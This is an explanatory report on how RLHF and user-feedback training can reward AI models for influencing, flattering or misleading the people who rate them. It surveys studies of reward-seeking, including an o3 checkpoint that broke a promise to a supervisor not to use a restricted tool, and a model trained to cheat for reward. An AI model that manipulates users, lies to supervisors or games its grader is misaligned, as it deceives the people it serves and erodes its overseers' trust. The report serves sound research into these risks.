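A tactic can earn a high reward even if the model first learned it elsewhere, such as from the text it was initially trained on. To test whether training selected a tactic such as guilt-tripping for its effect on raters, researchers can train two copies of a model from the same starting point, with the same prompts and algorithm, and change only the raters. One copy would get raters who respond to guilt, and the other would get raters who do not, perhaps because they check each reply against the facts of the case. If guilt-tripping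 spread only in the first copy, its effect on the raters would explain the spread, whereas an equal spread in both copies would have some other cause. Simulated raters would make the experiment cheaper, but the result would then depend on how well they imitated people.

Manipulation differs from teaching in that the person would reject it if fully informed. Researchers could tell Erin everything relevant, including the true deadline, her chances of success and how the assistant had influenced her, and then ask her to rate the conversation again. Withdrawing her thumbs-up would mean she rejected what the assistant did, while keeping it would leave little reason to call the assistant's influence manipulation.

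Developers can also use such hindsight ratings for training, but they are flawed as a measurement because the system has already changed the person giving them. After being influenced, Bob might learn exactly how he became a conspiracy theorist and still be grateful. Researchers could describe the whole episode to similar people who had not been through it and ask whether they would accept it. This helps in Bob's case, but Diana, when tired, would also refuse her trainer's nudges. Re-rating can reveal a disagreement between the two groups but cannot resolve it.

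### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Even evidence for all four links would not show that a model wants good ratings. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained models do not, in general, aim at reward. A model can learn to produce high-scoring responses without representing the idea of reward at all. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, describes the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

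Turner's point is sound, but it does not undermine any of the four links. Some orchids attract male bees with flowers that resemble female bees, although orchids don't plan. Similarly, training can select replies for their effect on raters while teaching the model only a habit of soothing people who complain.

The distinction matters more for predicting how a model will behave in new situations. Suppose a developer switches to raters who value bluntness. A model with a soothing habit will keep soothing Erin until further training changes it, but a model that infers what its raters reward will change its manner as soon as it detects the switch. The second model may also behave unpredictably where it infers that nobody is rating it, and it comes closer to meeting the criterion of intent. Both models behave the same way, however, as long as raters like soothing replies.

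### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a test that can tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automatic test. Reading the model's written reasoning does not measure reward-seeking reliably, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Nor does telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

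They therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, including news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature of the output, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that each party's preference took about 4,600 documents to describe. The researchers began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They then measured the

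grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it and the other party does not) − (rate of the feature when the other party wants it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to give the parties conflicting preferences because, in preliminary trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that aimed to please users then looked the same as one that aimed to please its grader.

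To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

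The main experiment used saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, when it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

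| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Those describing a grader that rewards honesty largely stopped it from lying. This is strong evidence that this checkpoint's beliefs about its grader affected whether it kept its promise.

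This is only indirect evidence about RLHF because the training run focused on capabilities, the documents described an automatic code grader, and the model had no human rater to influence. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. They suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders only in tasks like those in its reinforcement learning.

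*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

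The same method could test a chat assistant. In an online discussion of the paper, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, but said they had not explored such uses much. To test Erin's assistant, researchers could teach one copy that raters reward calm conversations while users want candour, and teach another the reverse. If the assistant talked users out of complaints mainly when it believed raters rewarded calm, it would be pursuing ratings rather than just following a habit.

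### Which traits training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing and measuring the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

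*Physics of RL* explains the intuition with a simpler model, which its author compares to the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection. Let p be the share of a model's responses that involve reasoning about reward, and let Δ be the extra reward that these responses earn on average. In its basic form, the equation for the growth of p over training time t is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

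The share grows whenever Δ is positive. If Δ stays at 0.1, a trait that starts in one response in a hundred reaches half of all responses after about 46 units of training time. A trait that starts in one response in a million is 10,000 times rarer but takes only three times as long, about 138 units. These times assume that nothing else slows the growth. In RLHF, the KL penalty would slow it and could stop it at a low level.

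In the post's model, Δ changes. The system also learns ordinary skills for each environment, and learning them quickly can remove the advantage of reasoning about reward. But an ordinary skill may help in only a few environments, while reasoning about reward may help in many. As the number of environments grows, reasoning about reward gets more practice and can win even if it was very rare at the start. The author acknowledges that the model relies on strong and unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at ordinary skills never makes reasoning about reward more effective.

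This logic could also apply to influence on raters, even if the model never reasons about reward. Preference training covers many subjects that require different knowledge, but raters may favor warmth and confidence in all of them. If so, a warm and confident manner would earn reward on almost every subject. This is a conjecture about RLHF. Researchers could test it by varying the range of prompts while keeping the raters the same.

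Even if training selected for such a strategy, the model's motive would still be uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should also take seriously models that have similar motives but pose different risks. For example, an assistant might come to value Erin's thumbs-up for its own sake and keep seeking it after its developer stopped using thumbs-up ratings for training.

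## Which objective each form of RLHF resembles

Erin gave her thumbs-up at the end of the conversation. The app could instead have asked for a rating after every reply, or asked what she wanted before the conversation began. All three designs could use the same training algorithm, but their objectives would differ because Erin would be in a different state of mind when she gave her feedback.

Suppose she starts out indignant, and one soothing reply leaves her resigned from then on. While indignant, she gives a soothing reply a 2 and help with her complaint a 7. Once resigned, she gives a soothing reply a 9 and help with her complaint a 4. The conversation lasts three replies.

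| When Erin judges | Three soothing replies | Three replies that help with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation (initial reward) | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |
| As each reply arrives (real-time reward) | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |
| Once, at the end (final reward) | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 |

Helping scores clearly higher than soothing under initial reward. Under real-time reward it scores only one point higher, and with a fourth reply soothing would lead by 29 to 28. Under final reward, soothing scores higher regardless of the number of replies.

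In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to real training methods. For each method, they ask which state of mind the feedback came from and then look for the objective that uses the same state.

### The assumptions and the cases

A learned reward function normally takes a situation and a response as input, but not the rater's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues make three assumptions under which it can still stand in for R_θ.

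The analysis assumes that the situation reveals the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback. Recommender systems come fairly close to meeting this assumption, because they hold a long record of what each user has liked and commented on. A chatbot may come close too, if the person rating its replies also wrote the earlier messages. The assumption is much harder to defend when the rater is an outside annotator, because the conversation contains no information about them.

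They also assume that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way under the same treatment. Developers usually train one reward model on ratings from many people. If two users in the same state would react identically, the system can do just as well without telling them apart.

Finally, they assume that training covers the situations and cognitive states the system will meet, and that the learned reward is accurate across them. A large and varied group of raters makes this seemingly demanding assumption more plausible, because most of the relevant states will have occurred in at least one rater.

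If all of this holds, the learned reward equals R_θ for some θ, and how developers collected the feedback determines which θ. A system that maximises the learned reward then maximises the corresponding DR-MDP objective, even though nobody wrote θ into the program. Carroll and colleagues give an informal proof of this for three cases and say that others are possible.

With *feedback from the current state*, the person rates each step in the state they are in at the time. The reward model learns how indignant Erin rates replies to indignant Erin, and how resigned Erin rates replies to resigned Erin. It never learns how indignant Erin would rate the replies she would get once resigned, because nobody asks her to rate them. Adding up these scores gives real-time reward.

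The person may judge every step from a single state, which varies between interactions depending on how each one went. If it is their state at the end, the objective is final reward, and the system can plan to bring about whichever final state would give the highest reward. If it is their state at the start, the objective is initial reward.

With *feedback from a fixed state*, the judge stays the same whatever happens in the interaction, and might never take part in it. For example, a panel of consumer advisers might have set the scores for every kind of reply last year. The system would apply those scores whatever mood Erin was in.

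### Two matches for standard RLHF

Carroll and colleagues match standard RLHF to two different objectives, depending on what counts as a step.

If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, then reading a response is itself an interaction. Every token can shift the annotator's opinion a little. When the annotator chooses a winner, they judge the whole response from the state they have reached by the last token, so the objective resembles final reward. On this view, training may lead a model to win annotators over by any means available, "such as flattery, authoritativeness, or hiding information".

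If the whole reply counts as one step, nothing after the reply affects the reward, so the objective resembles myopic reward. A model trained this way can still hold a long conversation, but it treats each turn as a new one-step problem.

These two matches seem to imply different levels of danger. In Bob's case, the system leaves natural Bob alone under myopic reward but turns him into a conspiracy theorist in a single step under final reward. Yet the training is the same whether we count steps in replies or tokens. The difference depends on whether reading the response changes the annotator before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues leave this open, saying that the reward could belong to the state before or after the reply, "depending how one models the feedback". But annotators rate a response after reading it, so taken literally, the reward belongs to the state after reading. Myopic reward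 uses the state before, so it describes standard RLHF well only if reading doesn't change the annotator's relevant beliefs and feelings.

Let θ(y) be the state that an annotator is in after reading response y. The reward model then learns, roughly,

r(x, y) ≈ average over annotators of R_θ(y)(x, y)

The response y appears twice on the right because the annotator judges it and it also affects the annotator's state. A policy can therefore raise its score by improving the response or by making annotators think better of the same response. Suppose an annotator would score a wrong medical answer 2 based on her prior beliefs, but its confident tone convinces her and she scores it 5. Three of those points come from influence, and the reward model cannot separate them from the other two.

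In the method that Christiano and co-authors introduced in 2017, people compared clips of an agent's behaviour. This method also resembles final reward if each clip shows a complete episode, because viewers form an opinion as they watch and judge the whole clip from the state they are in at the end. The resemblance is weaker with shorter clips, because viewers would then judge different parts of one episode from different end-of-clip states. The clips also contain no information about the viewer, which breaks the assumption that the situation reveals the judge's state. Carroll and colleagues instead assume that every viewer starts each clip in the same state. The policy then never observes what viewers are thinking, but it still receives more reward, on average, for behaviour that wins them over.

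### Training over whole conversations

The matches are more direct when the person in the conversation also does the rating, and training looks further ahead than the next reply.

A developer could have users rate every reply, with a thumbs up or down or by choosing between two drafts before they can continue, and then train the model to maximise the total rating over the conversation. This resembles real-time reward, though Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not known to be common practice. TAMER, an older method in which a person gives live feedback to a learning agent, also resembles real-time reward, but that person usually watches the agent and isn't part of its task.

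If users instead give one rating to the whole conversation when it ends, the objective resembles final reward. (For simplicity, the match assumes that all conversations have the same length.)

The developer of Charlie's therapy chatbot first learns his preferences, then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations. This is an example of initial reward, provided that asking Charlie about his preferences doesn't change them. The resulting policy would tailor its influence to each user, moving them towards whichever state of mind would lead to the highest score by their original standards.

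Per-turn ratings may also fail to match real-time reward, because a reply can change Erin before she rates it. In the table of her scores, she rates the first soothing reply while still indignant and gives it 2. If the reply calms her first, she gives it 9, and three soothing replies earn 27, as they do under final reward. Asking for a rating at every turn captures the earlier Erin's judgment only if she rates each reply before it changes her.

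### Direct preference optimisation and AI feedback

Carroll and colleagues do not say which objective direct preference optimisation (DPO), AI feedback or training on users' replies resembles. This report extends the researchers' reasoning to these methods and has no separate source for the resemblances it gives.

DPO can use the same comparisons as standard RLHF, made by annotators in the same state, so it has the same two matches. It differs in how far training can search. When DPO uses only recorded pairs, a persuasive tactic becomes more likely only if the chosen responses contain it or something the model generalises from. Online DPO generates new responses during training and has a reward model pick the better one, so the policy can find versions of a tactic that no annotator saw.

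With AI feedback, the state θ belongs to a language model that acts as judge. The judge starts every comparison from the same instructions, so the assumption of a common starting state, which is doubtful for people, is almost literally true. The judge reads the response before giving its verdict, so the wording can still affect the outcome. AI feedback therefore resembles final reward with tokens as steps, or myopic reward with replies as steps, except that the influence is on a machine. An incentive to influence people would have to come from the judge's preferences. For example, the judge may have learned to prefer responses that sway people, or it may be instructed to predict how satisfied a user would be.

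A language model can also play the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from responses rated individually as good or bad, rather than from pairs of responses. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on the ratings.

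Some of these conversations lasted one turn, so they amount to rating a single reply. Others lasted two. In one set of two-turn conversations, the simulated user asked whether to do something risky, acted on the advice, and then rated the rest of the conversation partly by how the experience went. Later ratings can therefore reward earlier advice, as in a very short version of real-time reward. Whether the same tactics would earn good ratings from real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

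### Training on what users write next

Users often react to a reply without rating it, by complaining, asking for changes or saying thank you. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train directly on these reactions. The method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how probable each token of the original reply would have been. Training then raises the probability of tokens that became more probable and lowers the probability of those that became less probable. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet and objects to getting a full sentence, so training makes the extra words less probable.

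In this method, the user judges each reply just after reading it, and each update takes into account only the next message. The method therefore resembles final reward with a single step. If the assistant gives Erin a false deadline and she believes it, she'll thank the assistant instead of correcting it, and the reply won't be penalised.

The method also tracks the user's current preferences. In one experiment, a simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, for example from short, casual answers to detailed, professional ones, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. This is evidence against the kind of lock-in that initial reward can produce, though the researchers, not the model, caused the flip.

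Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation. They assume that a user tends to choose the next message that brings the most reward, and that the model, on seeing this message, revises the probability of its reply exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The average training signal for a reply y then comes to

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the user's hidden reward for the reply and Z(x, y) is a normalising term. They conclude that, under these admittedly idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward.

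The normalising term undermines that conclusion, because it also depends on y. The derivation also expresses the same quantity as the KL divergence between what the user writes after reply y and what the user would write on average in that situation. This is large whenever a reply strongly affects the next message, whether the effect is good or bad. Suppose the model gives two replies equally often. One draws thanks 90% of the time and a complaint 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Both get the same signal, about 0.37. A method that met the assumptions would therefore reward replies for changing what users say next, not for pleasing them.

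The real method probably avoids this because it breaks the second assumption. A model that followed Bayes' rule would treat a complaint as evidence of which reply provoked it. But the model is actually prompted to use the future message as guidance for its answer, so it looks for a reply that would have avoided the complaint. The experiments are better evidence than the derivation that the method works. After training on about 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to another model's.

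Kleine Buening and colleagues' concern about manipulation is mostly that users could manipulate the model, rather than that the model could manipulate users. They warn that users could exploit the updates to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from hostile ones.

### What developers report using

Williams and colleagues list three good reasons for developers to want feedback from users: it is free to collect, satisfied users are good for business, and it allows a model to adapt to each person. But users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response, which does not fit a method built on comparing responses.

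*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using hearts that people left on replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press on a reply to leave a heart, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They then trained a Llama model using this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

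The user leaves a heart after reading, and training scores one reply at a time. This too therefore resembles the final reward objective with a single step. The conversation history makes it more plausible than in ordinary RLHF that the situation reveals the rater's state.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who left them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They mention retention as a possible future target. A reward for retention would depend on the user's state much later, and everything the assistant said in the meantime could affect that state.

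A second Meta project, with Johns Hopkins University, uses the text of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The researchers tried two methods, both of which end in DPO.

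In one method, the model rewrites its reply in light of the user's complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. The reply is again judged from the state of a user who has read it. However, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies in the conversations with replies from a Llama model, so the users had reacted to a different system's answers.

The other method summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, which might say that the user likes numbers and concrete evidence. A reward model uses the description to score 64 candidate replies, and DPO trains the system on the best and the worst. This method comes closer than any other here to giving the system θ, but the description reflects what the user wanted in the past, and the user's reaction to the new reply plays no part. The objective resembles myopic reward, except that it scores replies by the user's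 past preferences. If an assistant had already shaped those preferences, the description would carry that influence forward.

Neither of the Meta papers adds up real users' ratings over a conversation, which is what a match to real-time reward would require.

The first six rows of the following table give the matches that Carroll and colleagues propose, and the other rows give the extensions.

| Variant | Step | Judging state | Nearest objective | Assumption relied on |
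|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Token | Annotator's, after the last token | Final reward | Every annotation starts from a common state |
| Standard RLHF | Reply | Annotator's, around the time of reading | Myopic reward | Reading does not change the annotator |
| 2017 method, full-length clips | Agent's action | Viewer's, at the end of the clip | Final reward | Every viewing starts from a common state |
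| Rating after every reply, total optimised | Reply | User's, at that reply | Real-time reward | The conversation reveals the user's state |
| One rating at the end | Reply | User's, at the end | Final reward | The conversation reveals the user's state |
| Preferences first, then long simulated conversations | Reply | User's, at the outset | Initial reward | Asking does not change the user |
| DPO on annotators' choices | Token or reply | As in standard RLHF | Final or myopic reward | As in standard RLHF |
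| AI feedback | Token or reply | Judge model's, around the time of reading | Final or myopic reward | For influence on people, the judge likes what sways people |
| KTO on simulated users, two turns | Reply | Simulated user's, at each reply | Short real-time reward | Simulated users react as people do |
| Hearts on single replies | Reply | User's, after reading | Final reward, one step | Ten turns of history reveal the user's state |
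| Users' next messages | Reply | User's, when writing back | Final reward, one step | The next message expresses the user's verdict |
| Reward based on a description of the user | Reply | User's, in past conversations | Myopic reward with a past judge | The description is accurate |

### A frozen reward model cannot be persuaded

A policy trained against a finished reward model has no rater to influence during the run, so a sceptic can fairly ask who it is supposed to be influencing.

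The reward model reflects the judgments of the people who gave the ratings, at the time they gave them. If confident wording swayed them, the reward model has learned to score confidently worded text higher. It then rewards the policy for wording that would have persuaded those raters, even though no one is reading the policy's output.

The hearts show how a frozen model passes on people's reactions. In the training data, messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues found that the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the version trained without hearts to 2.8% in the version trained with the most weight on hearts. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. It is unclear whether the hearts reflect influence on users. A warm goodbye may have cheered users up, or users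 may leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, which is also when goodbyes occur.

The objection does identify limits on what training can reward. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model cannot learn how people would react to a tactic unlike anything the raters saw. If it finds text that scores highly because of an error in the reward model, it has exploited the error without influencing anyone. It also cannot increase its reward by changing a rater now to get better ratings later. These limits loosen when developers release a model, collect new ratings of its output and train again, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation, because each round tests the latest tactics on the raters.

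### Annotators do not appear in the conversations they judge

If an outside annotator gives the rating, the prompt contains no information about their cognitive state, so the policy cannot adapt to it. Any influence rewarded in training is influence on the annotator, who isn't the person critics of RLHF worry about.

Training can reward a policy for influencing annotators even if the policy has no information about a particular annotator's state, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well across all of them. A tactic that works on most annotators therefore earns a reward. The missing information only prevents the policy from choosing its tactic to suit the person.

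Whether influence on annotators carries over to users depends on the tactic. Confident wording can mislead both, because they read the same words and may know equally little about the subject. Guilt affects them differently, because an annotator with no broken washing machine has no complaint to feel guilty about. The annotator may well notice that the assistant is pressuring Erin and rate the response lower.

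An incentive to influence the annotator could also become an incentive to influence the user, because the annotator may read the user's messages. If annotators judge whole conversations and a user, Erin, ends one by saying she feels much better, they may take this as a sign of good service. The assistant would then get more reward for making users sound satisfied. This incentive doesn't arise when annotators judge a single reply without seeing how the user reacted to it. The objection therefore weakens the claim about standard RLHF the most, and hardly affects the claim about methods that train on users' own ratings.

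### Each annotation has to start from a common state

The token-level match for standard RLHF treats each response as if it began with a fresh annotator. Real annotators read responses one after another, and each response affects how they read the next. They also get tired and pick up habits over a day's work.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that written guidelines might bring annotators to a common starting point. The match can also hold when starting points vary somewhat. If annotators' moods vary for reasons unrelated to the responses, the reward model learns an average over moods, and a response that tends to improve people's opinion of it still gets more reward. Showing the two responses in random order would similarly even out much of the advantage of coming first or second. AI judges need this precaution too, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had theirs assess every pair twice with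 the positions swapped.

Randomizing the order does not help when one response affects how the rater judges the other. For example, a response might warn that many sources get this question wrong, which would make a rater doubt the other response whichever they read first. The rater's state then depends on both responses at once. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response its own score, so it cannot represent this effect, and neither can an objective that assumes a fresh start each time. The warning may still raise the response's average score, but part of that score would come from the comparison and would have little relevance to a user who sees only one answer.

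### Persuasion by one answer is hardly a change of preference

Someone who finds an answer convincing has usually changed their mind about that answer, not about what they want, so calling this a new reward function seems excessive. Carroll and colleagues admit that their token-level match is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes".

The framework counts a change in the rater's beliefs as influence, because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences. A model that gets a higher rating by giving the rater a false belief has done so by influencing the rater. But an accurate explanation also counts as influence, so for single answers, the resemblance between RLHF and this objective shows that ratings can reward persuasion, but not whether the persuasion is deceptive or honest.

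An objective could make that distinction by separating beliefs from preferences. Carroll and colleagues mention one that judges every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. A false deadline would get no reward, since a correctly informed Erin would reject it, while a true explanation would keep its reward. But developers would need to know which beliefs are correct, and they often rely on raters because they have no other way to check an answer.

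The objection also means that the examples of Bob's conversion and Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought apply less well. Both involve lasting changes that alter later ratings, whereas an annotator briefly impressed by one answer goes on to the next task much as before. The match with final reward therefore supports a worry about misleading or flattering answers far better than one about lasting changes in what people value.

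### When the assumptions fail

Carroll and colleagues offer their informal matches between forms of RLHF and objectives as a starting point for analysing a particular method. Which objective a method resembles depends largely on choices the method leaves open, such as what counts as a step and when the person changes.

If the assumptions fail and the reward model learns a mixture of preferences from different people in different moods, Carroll and colleagues treat the mixture as a single fixed reward function, which may not correspond to any state a real person could be in. They call this a "privileged reward", an objective that evaluates every step with one chosen reward function, although in this case nobody chose it. It can still favour influence, just as the initial reward objective pushes the ambitious man into poetry.

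The mixture can have some structure. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF combines different people's preferences by the Borda count. This is a voting rule in which an option earns a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. The Borda count has known flaws as a way of making collective decisions, and it doesn't depend on how voters came to hold their views, so a preference that flattery produced a minute ago counts as much as one held for years.

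Carroll and colleagues believe that their matches are probably favourable interpretations of current methods, and that the truth without the assumptions is likely to be messier and no better. But dropping an assumption can reduce flattery as well as increase it. Suppose flattery raises the score by 2 points with 30% of raters and lowers it by 1 point with the rest. A policy that can tell the two groups apart, as the first assumption requires, flatters only the 30%. A policy that cannot tell them apart would lose 0.1 points on average by flattering, so it flatters nobody. If the other raters took off only half a point, flattery would gain 0.25 points on average, and this second policy would flatter everyone.

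## How the length of the optimised interaction changes the incentive

Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, and nothing that happens later adds to the reward. A defender can therefore argue that it gives a model no incentive to change people. For example, a model isn't rewarded for winning a user's trust on Monday if training never counts the ratings that follow on Tuesday.

Optimising a single step is a good defence against influence that earns low ratings at first and higher ratings later. Bob's case fits this pattern, so a system that optimises a single step does not try to influence natural Bob.

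But influence can also earn reward within a single reply, as when a confident tone persuades an annotator to accept a wrong answer. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy: a model can pick up a user's views from the prompt and tailor its reply to win approval, all in one step. A reply may also run to several pages, which leaves room for persuasion. Optimising one reply at a time therefore limits the kinds of influence that training can reward, but does not remove the incentive to influence people.

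### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about horizons. Some advised developers to keep systems myopic, while others constructed cases in which influence is rewarded within one step. Chen's 2019 case study of YouTube's recommender system suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects, which can oppose each other.

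A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a difficult idea, or gradually changing what they want, might take ten steps. An agent whose training episodes last five steps cannot complete such a plan, so training cannot reward it for doing so. An agent with ten-step episodes could complete the plan, and could still do anything that is possible in five steps.

Changing a person uses up steps that could have earned reward in other ways, but a longer horizon also gives the system time to make up that loss. If influence loses C points at the start and then gains g points per step, it produces a net gain after more than C/g further steps. For Bob, C is 110 and g is 90, so two further steps are enough.

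A longer horizon can also weaken the incentive to influence people, because the total reward then includes later steps. A tactic that raises today's rating but leaves the person distrustful may reduce the total over twenty steps, even though it increases the reward for the first. This weakens the incentive only if the later rewards reflect the damage.

### When a long horizon guarantees influence

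Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal. Their theorem concerns a person with two cognitive states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after influence. There are finitely many situations and actions, and each action has a single, certain outcome. The person moves to θ_B only if the system takes an influence action in a particular situation, which the system must be able to reach. The person can never move back.

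Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, from following policy π when the situation is s and the person is in state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, h − 1, as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the influence action, and Π_A the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

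r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π_A in Π_A. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. In other words, if the system can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, it will change them, given enough time.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the situation where influence is possible, takes the influence action and then follows π. The route has a fixed length, so any loss along it, however large, disappears from the average as the horizon grows. The averages exist because, with finitely many situations and no randomness, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle. The constructed policy's average is therefore higher than that of each policy in Π_A by more than ε, so for every sufficiently large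 horizon H, its total is higher by more than εH. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, the constructed policy beats them all beyond some horizon, and no policy in Π_A can be optimal from then on.

These conditions exclude most real people, who have more than two states of mind, react unpredictably and often change back. They even exclude Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, although the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also gives no general figure for how long the interaction must be.

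It also counts late steps as fully as early ones, whereas many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. If each step counted half as much as the one before, converting Bob would never increase the total reward. The later gains of 90 at each step would add up to at most 45 + 22.5 + 11.25 + … = 90, which is less than the initial loss of 110.

The theorem concerns real-time reward, so the problem of comparing scores from different states of mind applies to it too. Like the definition of an influence incentive, it does not distinguish good influence from bad.

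### Clickbait, which pays only at short horizons

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that a longer horizon discourages. Clickbait earns a recommender system a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. The scores below are illustrative and lead to the same optimal policies as those in the paper. In this example, one step of ordinary news is assumed to restore the user's trust.

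| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned user | 1 | 0 |

Over one step, clickbait earns a reward of 8 and news earns 5. Over two steps, news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, while clickbait followed by news earns only 8 + 1 = 9. Over three steps, the best policy is to offer news twice and then clickbait, which earns 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. In general, the system earns the most by offering news until the last step and then clickbait, when there is no later step for the damage to affect.

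Most real services have no planned last step, so a system may look a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again from the new situation. If it looks two steps ahead, its plan always starts with news, so it never shows clickbait and earns a reward of 5 per step. If it looks only one step ahead, it alternates between clickbait and news and averages 4.5. A chatbot trained with standard RLHF resembles the system that looks one step ahead.

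YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. But a longer horizon can also reward other kinds of influence. They describe a hypothetical recommender system that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows, but learns to addict users, which takes longer.

Whether a longer horizon helps also depends on whose judgment sets the reward. Under initial reward, the system would use the trusting user's scores throughout, so clickbait would earn 8 per step and news 5 at every horizon. A frozen reward model could have a similar problem if it was trained on ratings from people who each judged one flattering reply, because those ratings don't show how a user feels after the tenth.

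### Influence that pays only at middle horizons

All three effects appear in turn in another example by Carroll and colleagues. The system chooses at the start whether to influence a person or do nothing, and cannot switch later. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, t = 0 and t = 1, while the person is still in their original state. From t = 2 the person is in the influenced state and the reward at each step is 11 − t, so it falls from 9 at t = 2 to zero at t = 11 and is negative after that.

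For horizons longer than two steps, the total from influence is

−20 + Σₜ (11 − t), for t = 2, 3, …, H − 1, which equals −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41

and the total from doing nothing is H.

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
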